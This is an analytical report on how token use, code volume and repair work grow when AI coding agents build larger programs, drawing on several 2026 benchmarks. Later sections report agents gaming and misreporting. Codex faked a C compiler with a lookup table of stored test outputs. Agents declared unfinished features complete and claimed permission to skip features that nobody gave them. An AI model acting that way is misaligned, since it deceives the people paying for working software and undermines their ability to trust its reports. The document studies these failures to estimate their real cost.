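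If work had stopped when the tests passed, `make` and any other large program with undiscovered gaps would presumably have been shorter. The exponent for code volume would then have been lower, but finishing the programs would have cost the same. A forecast based on a small finished program therefore holds only if the larger program meets the same standard of completeness.

A long program is not necessarily complete either. The agent's version of `less` is 12% longer than the original in the final count, but the researchers do not claim that their audits found everything.

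### What makes agents' code longer

Agents often rewrite code that they could reuse. Ma, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) by giving agents chains of five successive requirements on the same codebase. They built 75 chains from five Python libraries and ran them with eight combinations of model and harness. Each requirement started a new session, but the agent's earlier code stayed in place, and the instructions listed the functions in that code and encouraged the agent to use them.

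For each requirement, a reference solution showed which existing functions an agent could sensibly call. Agents called 83.9% of the suitable functions they had written themselves at the second requirement, but only 69.1% at the fifth. Every combination of model and harness opened at least 98.9% of these functions before writing new code, so agents had not overlooked the ones they didn't call.

Ma and colleagues also counted chains in which the agent had recreated most of an existing function's logic instead of calling it. The share rose from 13.8% after the first requirement to 50.8% after the fifth, while the share of tests passed barely changed. A chain stays in the count once it contains a single case, so the share would rise even if the agent duplicated code at a constant rate. If each requirement carried the same independent 13.8% risk, 52% of chains would contain a case by the fifth.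 The figures are therefore compatible with duplication that grows in proportion to the work done, although the fall in reuse suggests that something does get worse.

How much code an agent duplicates depends partly on the information the harness gives it. With Qwen3.7-plus, agents that received no information about earlier work called 30% of the suitable functions they had already written. A list of those functions raised the figure to 67.8%, while the full source code of the earlier work left it at 29.2%. The list came with encouragement to reuse functions and the source code did not, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the list from that of the encouragement. Still, a forecast of code volume based on a small project may be wrong if that project had a good index of its own functions and the larger one does not.

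*More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found similar evidence in changes that agents proposed to shared projects. These contained more "Type-4 clones" than human developers' changes did. Type-4 clones are pieces of code that do the same thing but are written differently, so a simple text search would miss many of them. Reviewers nevertheless responded less negatively to the agents' changes, so the duplicates are less likely to be removed.

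In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents running 15 models built Python programs and then extended their own code over three to eight steps, without seeing the tests. On average, 44% of the lines in the agents' code were redundant, compared with 19% in 473 human-written projects. The redundant share of the agents' code rose by about 1.4 percentage points per step.

A line counted as redundant if it duplicated the structure of other code or matched one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. The researchers based some of those patterns on code that agents had written, which probably makes agents look somewhat worse. The redundant share of the human projects' code rose by only 0.2 points per step, but each of those steps was a sampled change to the project, while each step for an agent was a whole new set of requirements. The comparison of how much code was redundant is therefore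 better evidence than the comparison of how fast that share grew.

Agents also add special cases where a general solution would be shorter. In one SlopCodeBench problem, Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. The agent first used a standard library to read command-line options, but by the end it had replaced the library with a loop that had a pair of nearly identical branches for each of seven options. An agent that can see its tests has another reason to add special cases, because writing a separate branch for each failing case is often the quickest way to make the tests pass.

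Instructions to avoid wasteful patterns help at the start. When Orlanski and colleagues gave three GPT models a list of such patterns to avoid, the redundant share of their code fell by about 28% to 36%. For two of the three models, quality still declined as the program grew. The instructions also raised the cost of each step, and for two of the models they lowered the share of steps that passed every test.

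Programs also grow when agents leave obsolete code in place after a change. *RepoClean* (2026) tested agents on 200 clean-up tasks from 34 Python projects. The agents struggled to remove obsolete code without breaking something, and they did not consistently remove it when repairing a program. The Wisconsin exponent largely excludes this code because the linker discarded unused functions before the count. An agent's full source folder could therefore grow faster than the fitted line suggests, and the customer has paid for the discarded functions too.

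Redundancy raises the scaling exponent only if its share of the code rises with size. At 1.4 points per step, the share would rise by about 10 points over the seven extensions of an eight-step problem, for instance from 39% to 49%. If the program's useful code grew tenfold in that time, its total length would grow by a factor of

10 × (1 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.49) = 12

which corresponds to an exponent of 1.08. Even that is on the high side, because one copy of any duplicated code has to stay. Growing redundancy could therefore explain an exponent of about 1.1, as in the Wisconsin data without cat and tac, but it is too small to explain 1.34.

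## How many tokens each line costs as the codebase grows

Tokens per line grow as the number of lines to the power b. Splitting them into two factors makes b easier to reason about:

tokens per line = turns per line × average tokens per turn

A turn is one call to the model plus the tool request it leads to. The context window limits the length of each prompt, and therefore the average tokens per turn, but the number of turns per line has no such limit. Once a program outgrows the window, b therefore depends mainly on whether the agent needs more turns per finished line.

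### How resent history adds up

Suppose that each turn adds d tokens to the history, counting both the model's output and the results of its tools. The harness sends d tokens on the first call, 2d on the second and nd on the nth. Total input over n turns is

d + 2d + ... + nd = d × n(n + 1)/2

With d = 1,000, 100 turns use about 5 million input tokens, even though the history ends at only 100,000 tokens. If the history could grow without limit, 1,000 turns would use about 500 million, or 99 times as many.

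In practice, the harness has to shorten the history before it exceeds the context window. If the harness clears the whole history every time it reaches 200,000 tokens, the agent gets 200 turns between clearings. Those 200 turns use about 20 million tokens, so 1,000 turns use about 100 million. The table extends this example, using an invented rate of ten finished lines per turn.

| Turns | Lines finished | Input, never cleared | Input, cleared at 200,000 tokens | Input per line, with clearing |
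|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.055 million | 0.055 million | 550 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 5.05 million | 5.05 million | 5,050 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 500.5 million | 100.5 million | 10,050 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 50,005 million | 1,005 million | 10,050 |

While the history fits in one context window, the total number of tokens sent grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. In longer projects, the harness clears the history each time it reaches a length W, so the average call sends about W/2 tokens. The total over n turns is then about n × W/2, which is proportional to the number of turns.

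Growing from 1,000 lines to 10,000 crosses the boundary and takes 20 times as many tokens, for an apparent scaling exponent of 1.3. The next tenfold increase takes only ten times as many, so an exponent fitted to small projects can be too high for large ones. Fixed instructions and tool descriptions have the opposite effect and can make the fitted exponent too low.

The formula also shows that a larger context window can use more tokens. A harness that lets the history grow to a million tokens sends about 500,000 per call on average, five times as many as in the example. The typical request in the Pegatron record was also close to 500,000 tokens.

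Compaction differs from clearing because it leaves a summary in the prompt, and the agent may then reopen files whose details the summary left out. If the summary and the reopened files take up B tokens, only W − B tokens of each window go to new work. The run then needs about

W / (W − B)

times as many windows, assuming that rereading adds as many tokens per turn as new work does. With W at 200,000, a B of 50,000 raises total input by a third, 100,000 doubles it and 150,000 quadruples it. If every change needs about the same amount of background, B stays constant and tokens per line stay flat. If a larger program needs more background for each change, tokens per line rise, and they rise steeply as B approaches W.

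### Why quadratic attention does not imply a hundredfold bill

In a language model, attention compares each token with the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. People often argue that, because of this quadratic growth, ten times as much code must cost a hundred times as much.

This is little help in predicting the bill, because providers charge by the token and not by the comparison. It is also a poor guide to computation. The computation for attention depends on the length of the prompt, and a 100,000-line codebase doesn't produce prompts ten times as long as a 10,000-line one if both agents use context windows of the same size.

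The quadratic growth in what customers pay comes from resending the history, and it would occur even if the model's computation were proportional to prompt length. The table separates the effect of resending from the effect of computation for n turns inside one context window.

| Quantity | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the harness sends | grows as n² | grows as n² |
| Tokens the model processes afresh | grows as n² | grows as n |
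| Comparisons in attention | grows as n³ | grows as n² |

Without caching, each call repeats all the comparisons for a growing history, so the total number of comparisons grows cubically. The provider can avoid this repetition by caching its earlier work and comparing only the new tokens with the stored ones.

Descriptions of caching seem to disagree because they count different tokens. InfoQ (2026), reporting on the Codex agent loop, says caching makes the model's work linear instead of quadratic, which is true of the tokens it processes afresh. exe.dev's *Expensively Quadratic* shows that the cost of cache reads still grows quadratically, because customers pay for stored tokens on every call.

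Ten times as much code can still take about a hundred times as many tokens if both projects fit in one context window. In the example, going from 10 turns to 100 takes 92 times as many tokens. For larger projects, token use would grow a hundredfold only if the agent needed ten times as many turns per line.

### What caching changes

Under Anthropic's price structure, the input bill for n turns inside one window is

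(0.1 P × d × n(n − 1)/2) + (1.25 P × d × n)

where P is again the list price of an input token. The left-hand part is for cache reads and the right-hand part for cache writes. At $5 per million tokens, the 100-turn example costs $3.10 instead of $25.25, before the charge for output. Cache reads overtake cache writes after 26 turns.

If the context is cleared at 200,000 tokens, 1,000 turns cost about $56 with caching and $503 without it. Ten times as many turns cost 18 times as much with caching and 20 times as much without it. In this example, caching greatly reduces the cost but has little effect on how fast it grows.

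The length of the history can matter as much as the number of turns. Martin Alderson's *Watch out for cache read costs* gives the example of a 100-turn run of Claude Opus 5 with an average prompt of roughly 330,000 tokens, where cache reads cost $16.31. In the example above, where the prompt averages about 50,000 tokens, they cost $2.48. Alderson also estimates that the price of cache reads is many times the cost of the memory that holds the stored text, though he concedes that he leaves out other expenses. If he is right, providers have room to cut the price.

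A small change near the beginning of the prompt can eliminate this saving. InfoQ reports that Codex once listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order, which caused cache misses.

Providers store text for a limited period, such as five minutes, so a test run that takes longer can also cause a miss. The next call then has to store the whole history again, which costs $1.25 instead of $0.10 for a 200,000-token history at the prices above. Larger programs tend to have slower builds and tests, so their average price per token could rise even if they need no more tokens per line.

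### How much of the program an agent has to read

Suppose an agent reads the whole program before adding each 100 lines, at ten tokens per line. Building 10,000 lines takes 100 additions to a program that averages 5,000 lines, so the agent reads 5 million tokens. Building 100,000 lines takes 1,000 additions to a program that averages 50,000 lines, so the agent reads 500 million tokens, or 100 times as many, before counting any resending.

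If the agent instead finds and reads 1,000 relevant lines each time, the totals are 1 million and 10 million, and the amount read per line of code stays the same. Coding agents usually work more like this, searching with tools such as grep, which lists the lines that match a pattern. The computer can scan a million lines without using any tokens, because only the matches enter the prompt.

How well this works depends partly on how the code is written. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, tested this with six pairs of codebases, each about 26,000 to 137,000 lines long, excluding comments. The two versions in a pair behaved the same, but one had far more violations of the rules in SonarQube, a code analyser sold by SonarSource, where both researchers work. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 33 tasks, ten times on each version, 660 runs in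 total.

Agents completed the tasks about equally well on both versions, passing 91.3% of held-out tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code. On the cleaner code, they used 7.1% fewer input tokens and returned to files they had already edited 34% less often. The reduction in input tokens was larger (10.7%) for tasks that involved several modules, but for tasks centred on one complicated piece of code, agents used 1.8% more on the cleaner version.

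In one task, on the Java library BCEL, the messier version of the code had the relevant logic in two functions of several hundred lines each. The cleaner version split each of them into about ten named functions. Its files were no shorter, but the agents used 35% fewer input tokens because they could search for the right function by name instead of reading through a long one. In another task, the cleaner version split up the surrounding code but left the main logic unchanged, and the agents used 8% more input tokens.

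These results suggest that untidy code alone has a small effect on b. If a program went from the cleaner condition to the messier one while growing tenfold, the average difference of 7.1% would add about 0.03 to b. The effect on individual tasks ranged from 47% fewer tokens to 44% more. The comparison covers only single tasks, so it doesn't include any increase in token use that builds up when an agent works on its own messy code for weeks.

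### Longer files

File size may affect token use more than code tidiness does. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) studied 465 changes that agents had proposed to 246 software projects. The researchers registered their main analysis before they had complete results. Four agents reviewed each change, and a fifth fixed the problems they found. The researchers repeated this process with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.6 and Claude Sonnet 5.

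CodeHealth is a score from 1 to 10 for how easy code is to maintain. CodeScene, which employs one of the researchers, sells the tool that calculates it. Among changes with the same number of edited lines, each additional point was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, depending on the model. Token use differed by 22% to 35% between a typical change to unhealthy code and a typical change to healthy code.

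But unhealthy code also came in much longer files, with a median of 2,146 lines compared with 128 for healthy code. When the researchers added file size to the analysis, the effect of CodeHealth was no longer distinguishable from zero for any of the models. They still interpret file size as part of how poor structure raises costs, because long files often result from the faults that CodeHealth penalises, but their data cannot separate the effect of file size from that of poor structure.

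Doubling the total length of the files involved was associated with about 13% more tokens for two models and 6% more for Qwen3.6. At that rate, files ten times as long would need about 50% more tokens for the first two models and 21% more for Qwen3.6 (exponents of 0.18 and 0.08). This is probably because the agents' reading tool returned at most 500 lines per call, so reading all of a 2,146-line file took five calls. A program that grows by adding files of the same length would avoid these extra tokens, but agents do not always build programs that way. In ProgramBench, they used far fewer files than the original programmers did.

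The number of edited lines had the strongest association with tokens in the study, with exponents of 0.33, 0.45 and 0.60 for the three models. A change with ten times as many edited lines therefore took about two to four times as many tokens to review and fix. The agents probably used many of the tokens for each change to learn the surrounding code, which they had to do even for a small edit. An agent that builds a program in many tiny steps, each in a new session, may have to relearn the code every time.

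The same study shows how a tool that returns too much text can increase token use. Codebases can contain files generated by other programs, with single lines that are megabytes long. At first, two of the study's tools limited the number of lines they returned but not their length, and the tool that displayed changes had no limit. One tool call returned 11.3 million characters. One review session used 1.8 million input tokens, at least 100 times as many as a normal session on a similar change. The researchers fixed the tools and repeated the affected runs, but an ordinary customer might only have seen an unexplained cost.

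### Searching very large codebases

Text search gets harder as a codebase grows, because common names match in more places. According to Daniel Vaughan's *The 400K LOC Threshold* (2026), ordinary search and file tools start to fail systematically at about 400,000 lines. This figure comes from Vaughan's account of a benchmark by Sourcegraph, which sells code search for agents.

Sourcegraph's *CodeScaleBench* (2026) tests agents on large codebases and on tasks that span several of them. It has 370 tasks from more than 40 open-source codebases, according to Sourcegraph's *Agent effectiveness*, and compares the same agent with and without the company's search tool. Sourcegraph's *Why coding agents fail in large codebases* reports an average cost per task of $0.51 with the tool and $0.73 without it. In one refactoring task, the agent without the tool made 96 tool calls in 84 minutes, reversed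 its approach six times and scored 0.32. With the tool, it made five searches, took 4.4 minutes and scored 0.68.

Sourcegraph chose which case to publish, and it says that whether the tool reduced cost depended on the type of task. It found the largest gains in speed and quality on tasks that involved the largest codebases or multiple codebases. This supports the idea that poor search becomes more expensive as a codebase grows, but it does not show how much more. If the whole 43% premium appeared during one tenfold increase in size, it would add about 0.16 to the exponent, or less if part of the premium already existed in smaller codebases.

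A more capable model may not solve the problem. Sourcegraph also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.698 on nine tasks with Sourcegraph's search tool, while the more powerful Claude Fable 5 scored 0.568 without it and cost almost twice as much per point. All nine tasks required a lot of searching, which favours the tool Sourcegraph sells. The results are evidence that search matters for such tasks, but weaker evidence that it matters this much in general.

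### Translated projects that cost less per line

Few studies report cost for whole projects of very different sizes. *ReCodeAgent* (Ibrahimzada, Kroening and colleagues, 2026) used four agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.5, to translate 118 projects from one programming language to another. One agent analysed the original project, one planned the work, one translated the code, and one ran the tests and reported failures for repair.

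The researchers' own numbers do not fit their claims that running time grew linearly with project size and that users could estimate the cost of a new project from its size. The average sizes and costs per line below are calculated from their reported totals.

| Translation | Projects | Average lines | Minutes per project | Cost per project | Cost per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python to JavaScript | 8 | 510 | 78 | $20 | $39 |
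| Go to Rust | 6 | 695 | 92 | $25 | $36 |
| C to Rust | 100 | 1,087 | 45 | $11 | $10 |
| Java to Python | 4 | 29,021 | 258 | $76 | $2.60 |

The Java projects were 42 times as long as the Go projects on average. If time had grown in proportion to size, the Java projects would have taken about 64 hours each, but they took just over four. The C projects were longer than the Go and Python ones but took less time. When the Java projects are compared with each of the other groups, cost grew as size raised to a power between 0.3 and 0.6, so cost per line fell as size rose.

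The paper also gives an overall average of $15.30 per project. This average is low because 100 of the 118 projects are in the cheapest group, so it would be a bad estimate for a 29,000-line project. Weighting the four group averages by the number of projects gives about $14.50, and rounding doesn't fully explain the difference.

The reported token counts are harder to use. They average 2.5 million input and 1.4 million output tokens for the Java projects. At Sonnet 4.5's list prices of $3 and $15 per million, those tokens would cost about $29, not $76. The counts probably leave out cache reads, so dividing them by lines would understate the tokens per line.

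There are several reasons not to apply the low exponents to new programs. Each group used a different pair of languages, and the C projects came with translated tests, which saved the agents work. The Go and Python translations passed all of their original tests, but the Java ones passed 91% and the C ones 71%. Each agent had to stop after 5,000 seconds, which may have lowered the cost of difficult projects.

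Translation is also an unusually favourable task. The original code already settles the design, and the planning agent could schedule each piece after the pieces it depended on. When the researchers removed the agent that analysed the project, the others had to explore the codebase repeatedly and ran short of context. Removing an agent increased the number of actions by up to 29%. A good plan can therefore keep turns per line down, but a new program doesn't come with a tested plan.

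### How much two runs of the same task differ

When Bai and colleagues ran a task four times, the run that used the most tokens typically used twice as many as the run that used the fewest. Trivedi and Schmitt found similar variation, with a typical ratio of 2.5 across ten runs per task. More runs produce a wider range, and if token use follows a lognormal distribution, both ratios imply a standard deviation of about 30% to 35%.

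Gullstrand Heander and colleagues ran 27 of their reviews three times with each model. The standard deviation between runs was about 23% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 31% for Sonnet 5 and 56% for Qwen3.6. In a more extreme case, ten runs of one of Trivedi and Schmitt's tasks on the messier code used between 1.8 million and 14.3 million input tokens. Trivedi and Schmitt exclude the roughly 10% of runs furthest from the median from their averages, but a customer would have to pay for those too.

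Variation in cost between runs limits how precisely a pair of projects can measure scaling. If each cost has a standard deviation of 33%, one run at each of two sizes, ten times apart, gives the scaling exponent with a standard error of about 0.2. The effects of untidy code, longer files and weaker search are all smaller than that. Four runs at each size would halve the error.

Bai and colleagues found that agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files much more often in runs with high token use, and that success rates stopped improving at intermediate token use. Agents also used more tokens on problems that no model solved than on problems that all of them solved, by under 0.5 million for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. High token use can therefore be a sign that an agent is stuck.

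The cost breakdown for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits what we would expect when the history is resent on every turn. Cache reads were the largest cost in every phase of the work, from setup to final checks. In the run that the researchers examined turn by turn, the cost of cache reads rose steadily, while turns that opened new files, ran tests or wrote scripts caused spikes. The researchers call the growth of input exponential, but it was roughly quadratic because their harness resent the full history unchanged.

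Asking the agent to estimate its token use beforehand helps only a little. Bai and colleagues first let each agent inspect the codebase and gave it an example of a good estimate. Even the best forecasts, Sonnet 4.5's for its output tokens, accounted for only about 15% of the variation in actual use. Most models predicted input even less accurately, and their input estimates stayed low when actual use reached millions of tokens. The models may have estimated how much new text they would read without allowing for how often the harness would resend it.

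Sonnet 4.5 spent about a third of a task's cost on predicting that cost, and two older Claude models spent more than twice the task's cost. GPT-5.2 spent under 6%, and its predictions correlated moderately with actual costs. Such forecasts might help flag unusually expensive work, but they would be a weak basis for a budget.

### When tokens per line should stay flat

Tokens per line should stay roughly flat if both projects are long enough to fill the context window several times, the harness shortens the history at the same point in both, and each change depends on a limited part of the program that the agent can find by searching. This is most likely in a program made of many similar-sized files with distinctive names and few connections between modules. If the smaller project is so short that most of its tokens go to fixed overhead, tokens per line may fall as the program grows.

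Tokens per line should rise if the smaller project fits inside one context window and the larger one doesn't, but this increase stops once both projects are well beyond the window. They are likely to keep rising if files grow along with the program, searches return more irrelevant matches, or each change requires the agent to understand more of the code. Repeated testing and repair can also add turns.

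The measured effects suggest that reading and searching alone add between 0 and 0.2 to the exponent for projects beyond the first window. At the upper end, a tenfold increase in lines would take about 16 times as many tokens. Adding the separate estimates together would overcount, because long files, untidy code and poor search results often occur in the same places. The range is a judgement based on single tasks in existing codebases, since none of these studies had one agent build new programs at several sizes. The range would be too low for a tightly connected program in which the background needed for each change takes up most of the window.

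## How checking and repair grow with size

The estimate of 0 to 0.2 for reading and searching excludes the cost of making the program correct. An agent has to find and repair defects in its code, and a repair can break something that worked before. In a large program, finding and repairing defects can cost more than writing the code.

### A model of repairs that cause new defects

Suppose that a first draft contains D defects, and that each repair removes one defect but introduces r new ones on average. Repairing the original defects leaves rD new ones, repairing those leaves r²D, and so on. As long as r is below 1, the expected number of repairs is

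D + rD + r²D + ... = D / (1 − r)

| r | Repairs per original defect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 1 | No end |

A rise in r from 0 to 0.2 adds a quarter to the work, while a rise from 0.7 to 0.9 triples it. At r = 1, each repair creates as much work as it removes.

A larger program may have a higher r because it has more working features for a repair to break. If a repair has a 2% chance of breaking each feature that depends on the changed code, r is 0.1 with five such features and 1 with 50. A modular design keeps the number of dependent features small, so r may hardly rise.

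The next table shows what happens if r does rise. It assumes ten defects per thousand lines and that r rises by 0.3 each time the size grows tenfold. Both numbers are invented.

| Lines | Original defects | r | Repairs | Growth from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.3 | 14 | |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.6 | 250 | 17.5 times |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 10,000 | 40 times |

Someone who had built the two smaller programs would expect another 17.5-fold increase, to about 4,400 repairs, which is less than half the real number. At about 215,000 lines, r reaches 1 and the same agent, working in the same way, never finishes. This is hard to foresee from the 10,000-line project, because its defect count still falls steadily, by 0.4 per repair.

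The model is a simplified illustration. It assumes that the agent finds every defect, that all repairs cost the same and that r stays constant during the work. An agent with good tests can notice that a repair broke something and undo it. The stall would then consist of repeated failed attempts at the same defect, and the customer would pay for those too.

### How often changes break working code

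Studies that count how many changes break something give rough values of r. If each harmful change introduces one defect, r equals the share of harmful changes. *RippleGUItester* (2026), a paper on software testing, found that 12.2% of the code changes in its data introduced new bugs despite review and testing. The paper calls this figure conservative because some bugs are never detected or never traced to the change that caused them. An r of 0.122 would add 14% to the number of repairs.

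Agents appear to do somewhat worse, although the measurements differ. *TensorBench* (2026) tested agents on a framework for numerical computing and measured the share of patches that made at least one existing test fail. The share was 27.1% for Claude 4.6 and 16.1% for Claude 4.7. For Codex, it rose from 28.1% in version 5.3 to 36.7% in 5.4, then fell to 23.6% in 5.5, while the share of tasks solved rose with every version. A newer model may therefore finish more tasks and still break more code, and r from a project built with one model may not apply to the next model.

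Taken at face value, these shares imply between 1.2 and 1.6 repairs per original defect, which is far from the point where repair stalls. The true number could be higher, because a patch can break several things at once and existing tests miss some of the damage. It could also be lower, because many of these patches were probably larger than a typical repair.

*Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) tested AI models on repeated repairs to files that configure servers and cloud services. Of the repair steps, 24.8% made a security check fail that had passed before, and later steps reversed only 36.6% of these regressions. The average pass rate reached 83.1% after three rounds of repair and 83.4% after four, then fell to 82.6%. Defects remained, although the simple model with r near 0.25 predicts that they would soon run out. So the AI models probably could not fix some of them, or could fix them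 only by breaking something else.

Agents often break their own code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents worked through chains of requests on 140 codebases. For every model, regressions were the most common reason for the first failure in a chain, accounting for 37% to 55% of them. In 1,251 cases, a regression broke a test that protected existing behaviour, and in 1,111 of those the test came from an earlier request in the same chain.

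In one example, GPT-5.6 had to change some decorators (functions that modify other functions) so that programmers could combine them. It searched the project's history for behaviour it needed to preserve and found that the decorators were recent. It had added them itself in an earlier conversation it could no longer see. It concluded that nothing depended on their current behaviour, redesigned them and broke two tests. An agent that builds a small program in one session still has its earlier decisions in context, so this kind of mistake may only appear in larger projects.

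The structure of the code may also get worse as the project grows. In SlopCodeBench, where agents kept extending their own programs, Orlanski and colleagues found that complexity was about twice as concentrated in agents' code as in human-written projects. The best agent passed 14.8% of the 196 steps, and no agent completed a whole problem without failing a step. When complexity is more concentrated, more features may depend on each piece of code an agent repairs, which would raise r. But none of these studies measured r in programs of different sizes.

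### Audit rounds for small and large utilities

The Wisconsin rebuilds of ten Linux utilities come closer to showing how repair work varies with program size. Shafique and colleagues report that small utilities such as `ptx` and `tac` needed only a few rounds of the audit that compared each program with its manual, while `make` needed more than 20. `make` also went through 14 rounds of the security audit, compared with one or two for the smallest programs. `make` and `less` each took hundreds of commits.

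Some increase in the number of rounds is likely even if r stays the same. Suppose that each audit finds a share q of the remaining defects and that the repairs introduce r new ones each. Every round then multiplies the number of defects by

1 − q(1 − r)

With q = 0.5 and r = 0.2, each round leaves 60% of the defects. Going from 100 defects to one takes 9 rounds, and going from 1,000 to one takes 13 or 14. If every round covers the whole program, a program ten times larger needs about 15 times as much auditing.

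The agents' `make` is about nine times as long as their `ptx`, so this calculation predicts four or five extra rounds, but the number actually rose from a few to more than 20. If "a few" means three and each round covered the whole program, auditing `make` took about 60 times as much reading as auditing `ptx`. This comparison uses a single pair of programs and a guess about one of them, but it suggests that auditing can grow much faster than code.

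The record contains several possible reasons. Audits missed problems, such as a `grep` option that the agent had never implemented and that went undetected through four rounds. In `less`, one round fixed a resource leak, the next found three more places with the same fault, and a later round found another. Repairs also broke working features, more often in the larger programs.

Some audit findings were wrong. One finding for `grep` was that the program should reject a negative limit on the number of matching lines, although the manual defines a negative limit as no limit. The agent made this change and the next round reversed it, so the customer pays for both changes and ends up with the original program. Shafique and colleagues don't report how many defects each round found, so it is unclear how much of the extra work came from missed defects and how much from new ones.

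Even after this auditing, `make` needed the extra week of repairs described earlier before it could build real software. The researchers conclude that verification limits large agent-written programs more than code generation does. The agents' own reports were little help with verification, because the agents sometimes declared partly written features complete. They also claimed to have permission to skip features when nobody had given it.

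When the researchers fed random input to both versions of each utility, they found 19 distinct crashes and hangs in the human-written versions and five in the agents' finished versions. This is good evidence that repeated auditing can remove such faults, although a few of the agents' programs avoided a crash by doing less. For example, the original `dash` crashes on a certain nested command, while the agent's version rejects that kind of command as a syntax error.

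### Programs that pass their tests and fail in use

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents' programs pass the tests the agents can see but fail hidden ones. The benchmark has 30 programming tasks, each with a human-written or otherwise verified reference program that passes all the tests. The reference programs range from 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to 110,000 for an operating system kernel.

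For each task, the agent receives a written specification, starter code and a set of visible tests, which mostly check one feature at a time. The agent can run these tests as often as it likes while it improves the program. The researchers then run held-out tests that combine the same features in more realistic ways. The specification already requires these combinations, so a complete program should pass both sets. The main result is the gap between them:

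gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

The agents included Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source harness OpenCode with several other models. Nearly all passed almost all the visible tests, but their results on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code's average gap between the two was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts.

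The gap was larger on larger tasks. Its 90th percentile, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in reference size (28 in the paper's abstract). The worst gap was 21 points among tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points among those above 25,000.

Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21), so the fit can't usefully predict the gap for a particular program. Some small tasks had large gaps for their size, and some large tasks divided easily into separate parts. Customers can still use the fit to plan for the worst outcomes. If one run in ten has a gap above 20 points at 10,000 lines, a customer planning a 100,000-line program should allow for one run in ten having a gap above 47 points. The typical gap may not grow by the same 27 points.

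Several other things changed along with size:

- Tasks below 10,000 lines had 53 visible tests on average and those above 25,000 had 54, although the larger programs were about nine times as long. The number of tests per thousand lines therefore fell from about ten to just over one.
- Each step had a time limit of ten minutes, or 20 for compilers, so agents had less time per line on most large tasks.
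- Most of the small tasks were in Python, while the largest were in C or Go.

A customer who adds tests and time in proportion to the program might therefore see a smaller increase. Newer models might also do better, since the stronger models in the study had smaller gaps. But more attempts alone did not close the gap, which persisted through later steps and sometimes grew.

In the SQL database task, one program passed all of its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. SQL is a language for querying tables of data, and a single query can join two tables, group the resulting rows and keep only some of the groups. Agents often wrote separate code for each operation, and each piece passed its own visible tests. One held-out query that this program failed joined employees to their departments, grouped them by a column from the joined table and filtered the groups. The grouping code could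 not find columns that the join had added.

Repairing such a program can mean replacing the way its parts share data, which could require changes to every operation. (The SQL task has only 11 held-out tests, so each one moves the score by nine points.)

Adding visible tests that combine features had mixed results. On the SQL task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, presumably because the agent had a reason to make the operations work together. On the C compiler task, the gap rose by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. An agent may still be unable to fix the problems that better tests reveal.

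Zhao and colleagues also tested Anthropic's C compiler, the $20,000 project that the web tool uses to price other codebases. It passed 97.8% of the 46 visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out tests, a gap of 14.5 percentage points. Agents that attempted the same task in the benchmark had a median gap of 55 points.

Nearly all of the roughly 50 held-out failures involved invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. Anthropic had developed the compiler against a suite of more than 900 valid programs, which could not reveal this weakness. The compiler passed over 97% of the tests on valid programs that combined several features, so the parts of a large program can still work together, at least when the tests are thorough. The gap also depends heavily on the choice of tests, and would almost disappear without the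 61 tests of invalid programs.

### Whether "reward hacking" is the right name

Zhao and colleagues call the gap a measure of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a metric without achieving the goal behind it. At least one of their runs is a clear case. When asked to write a C compiler, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" recognised each test program and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

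Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure that managed its attempts discarded this version because the table scored higher.

The paper describes such deliberate exploits as rare and failures to combine features as much more common. It uses one name for both, arguing that both come from optimising a program against tests that measure only part of the goal. The choice of the lookup table supports this, because the procedure would have picked the higher-scoring program whether or not the exploit was deliberate.

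But a gap can also appear when nobody exploits anything, because tests that combine features are harder to pass. If each feature works correctly in 95% of the situations where a test uses it, independently of the others, the program passes 95% of tests that use one feature and 81% of those that use four, a gap of 14 points. Stronger models had smaller gaps, and the gap on the C compiler task grew after the researchers added tests. These results also suggest that many agents were unable to make the features work together.

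Most of what SpecBench measured is probably better called "failed integration," and the distinction affects cost estimates. A customer can often catch a lookup table by reading the code or running a few new inputs, and then reject the run. A database whose parts don't work together needs more design and repair, and the visible tests don't show how much. In either case, the cost of passing the visible tests is a lower bound on the cost of a working program, and if the gap grows with size, that bound is further below the true cost for larger programs.

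### Errors that lead to more errors

In the repair model, a defect causes trouble only when someone repairs it, but errors may also make a language model more likely to make further errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that requires no planning. At every turn, the model had to look up a word in a list it was given and add that word's number to a running total. Most of the models got the first turn right every time, but even the best one in this test, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without error in fewer than half of its runs.

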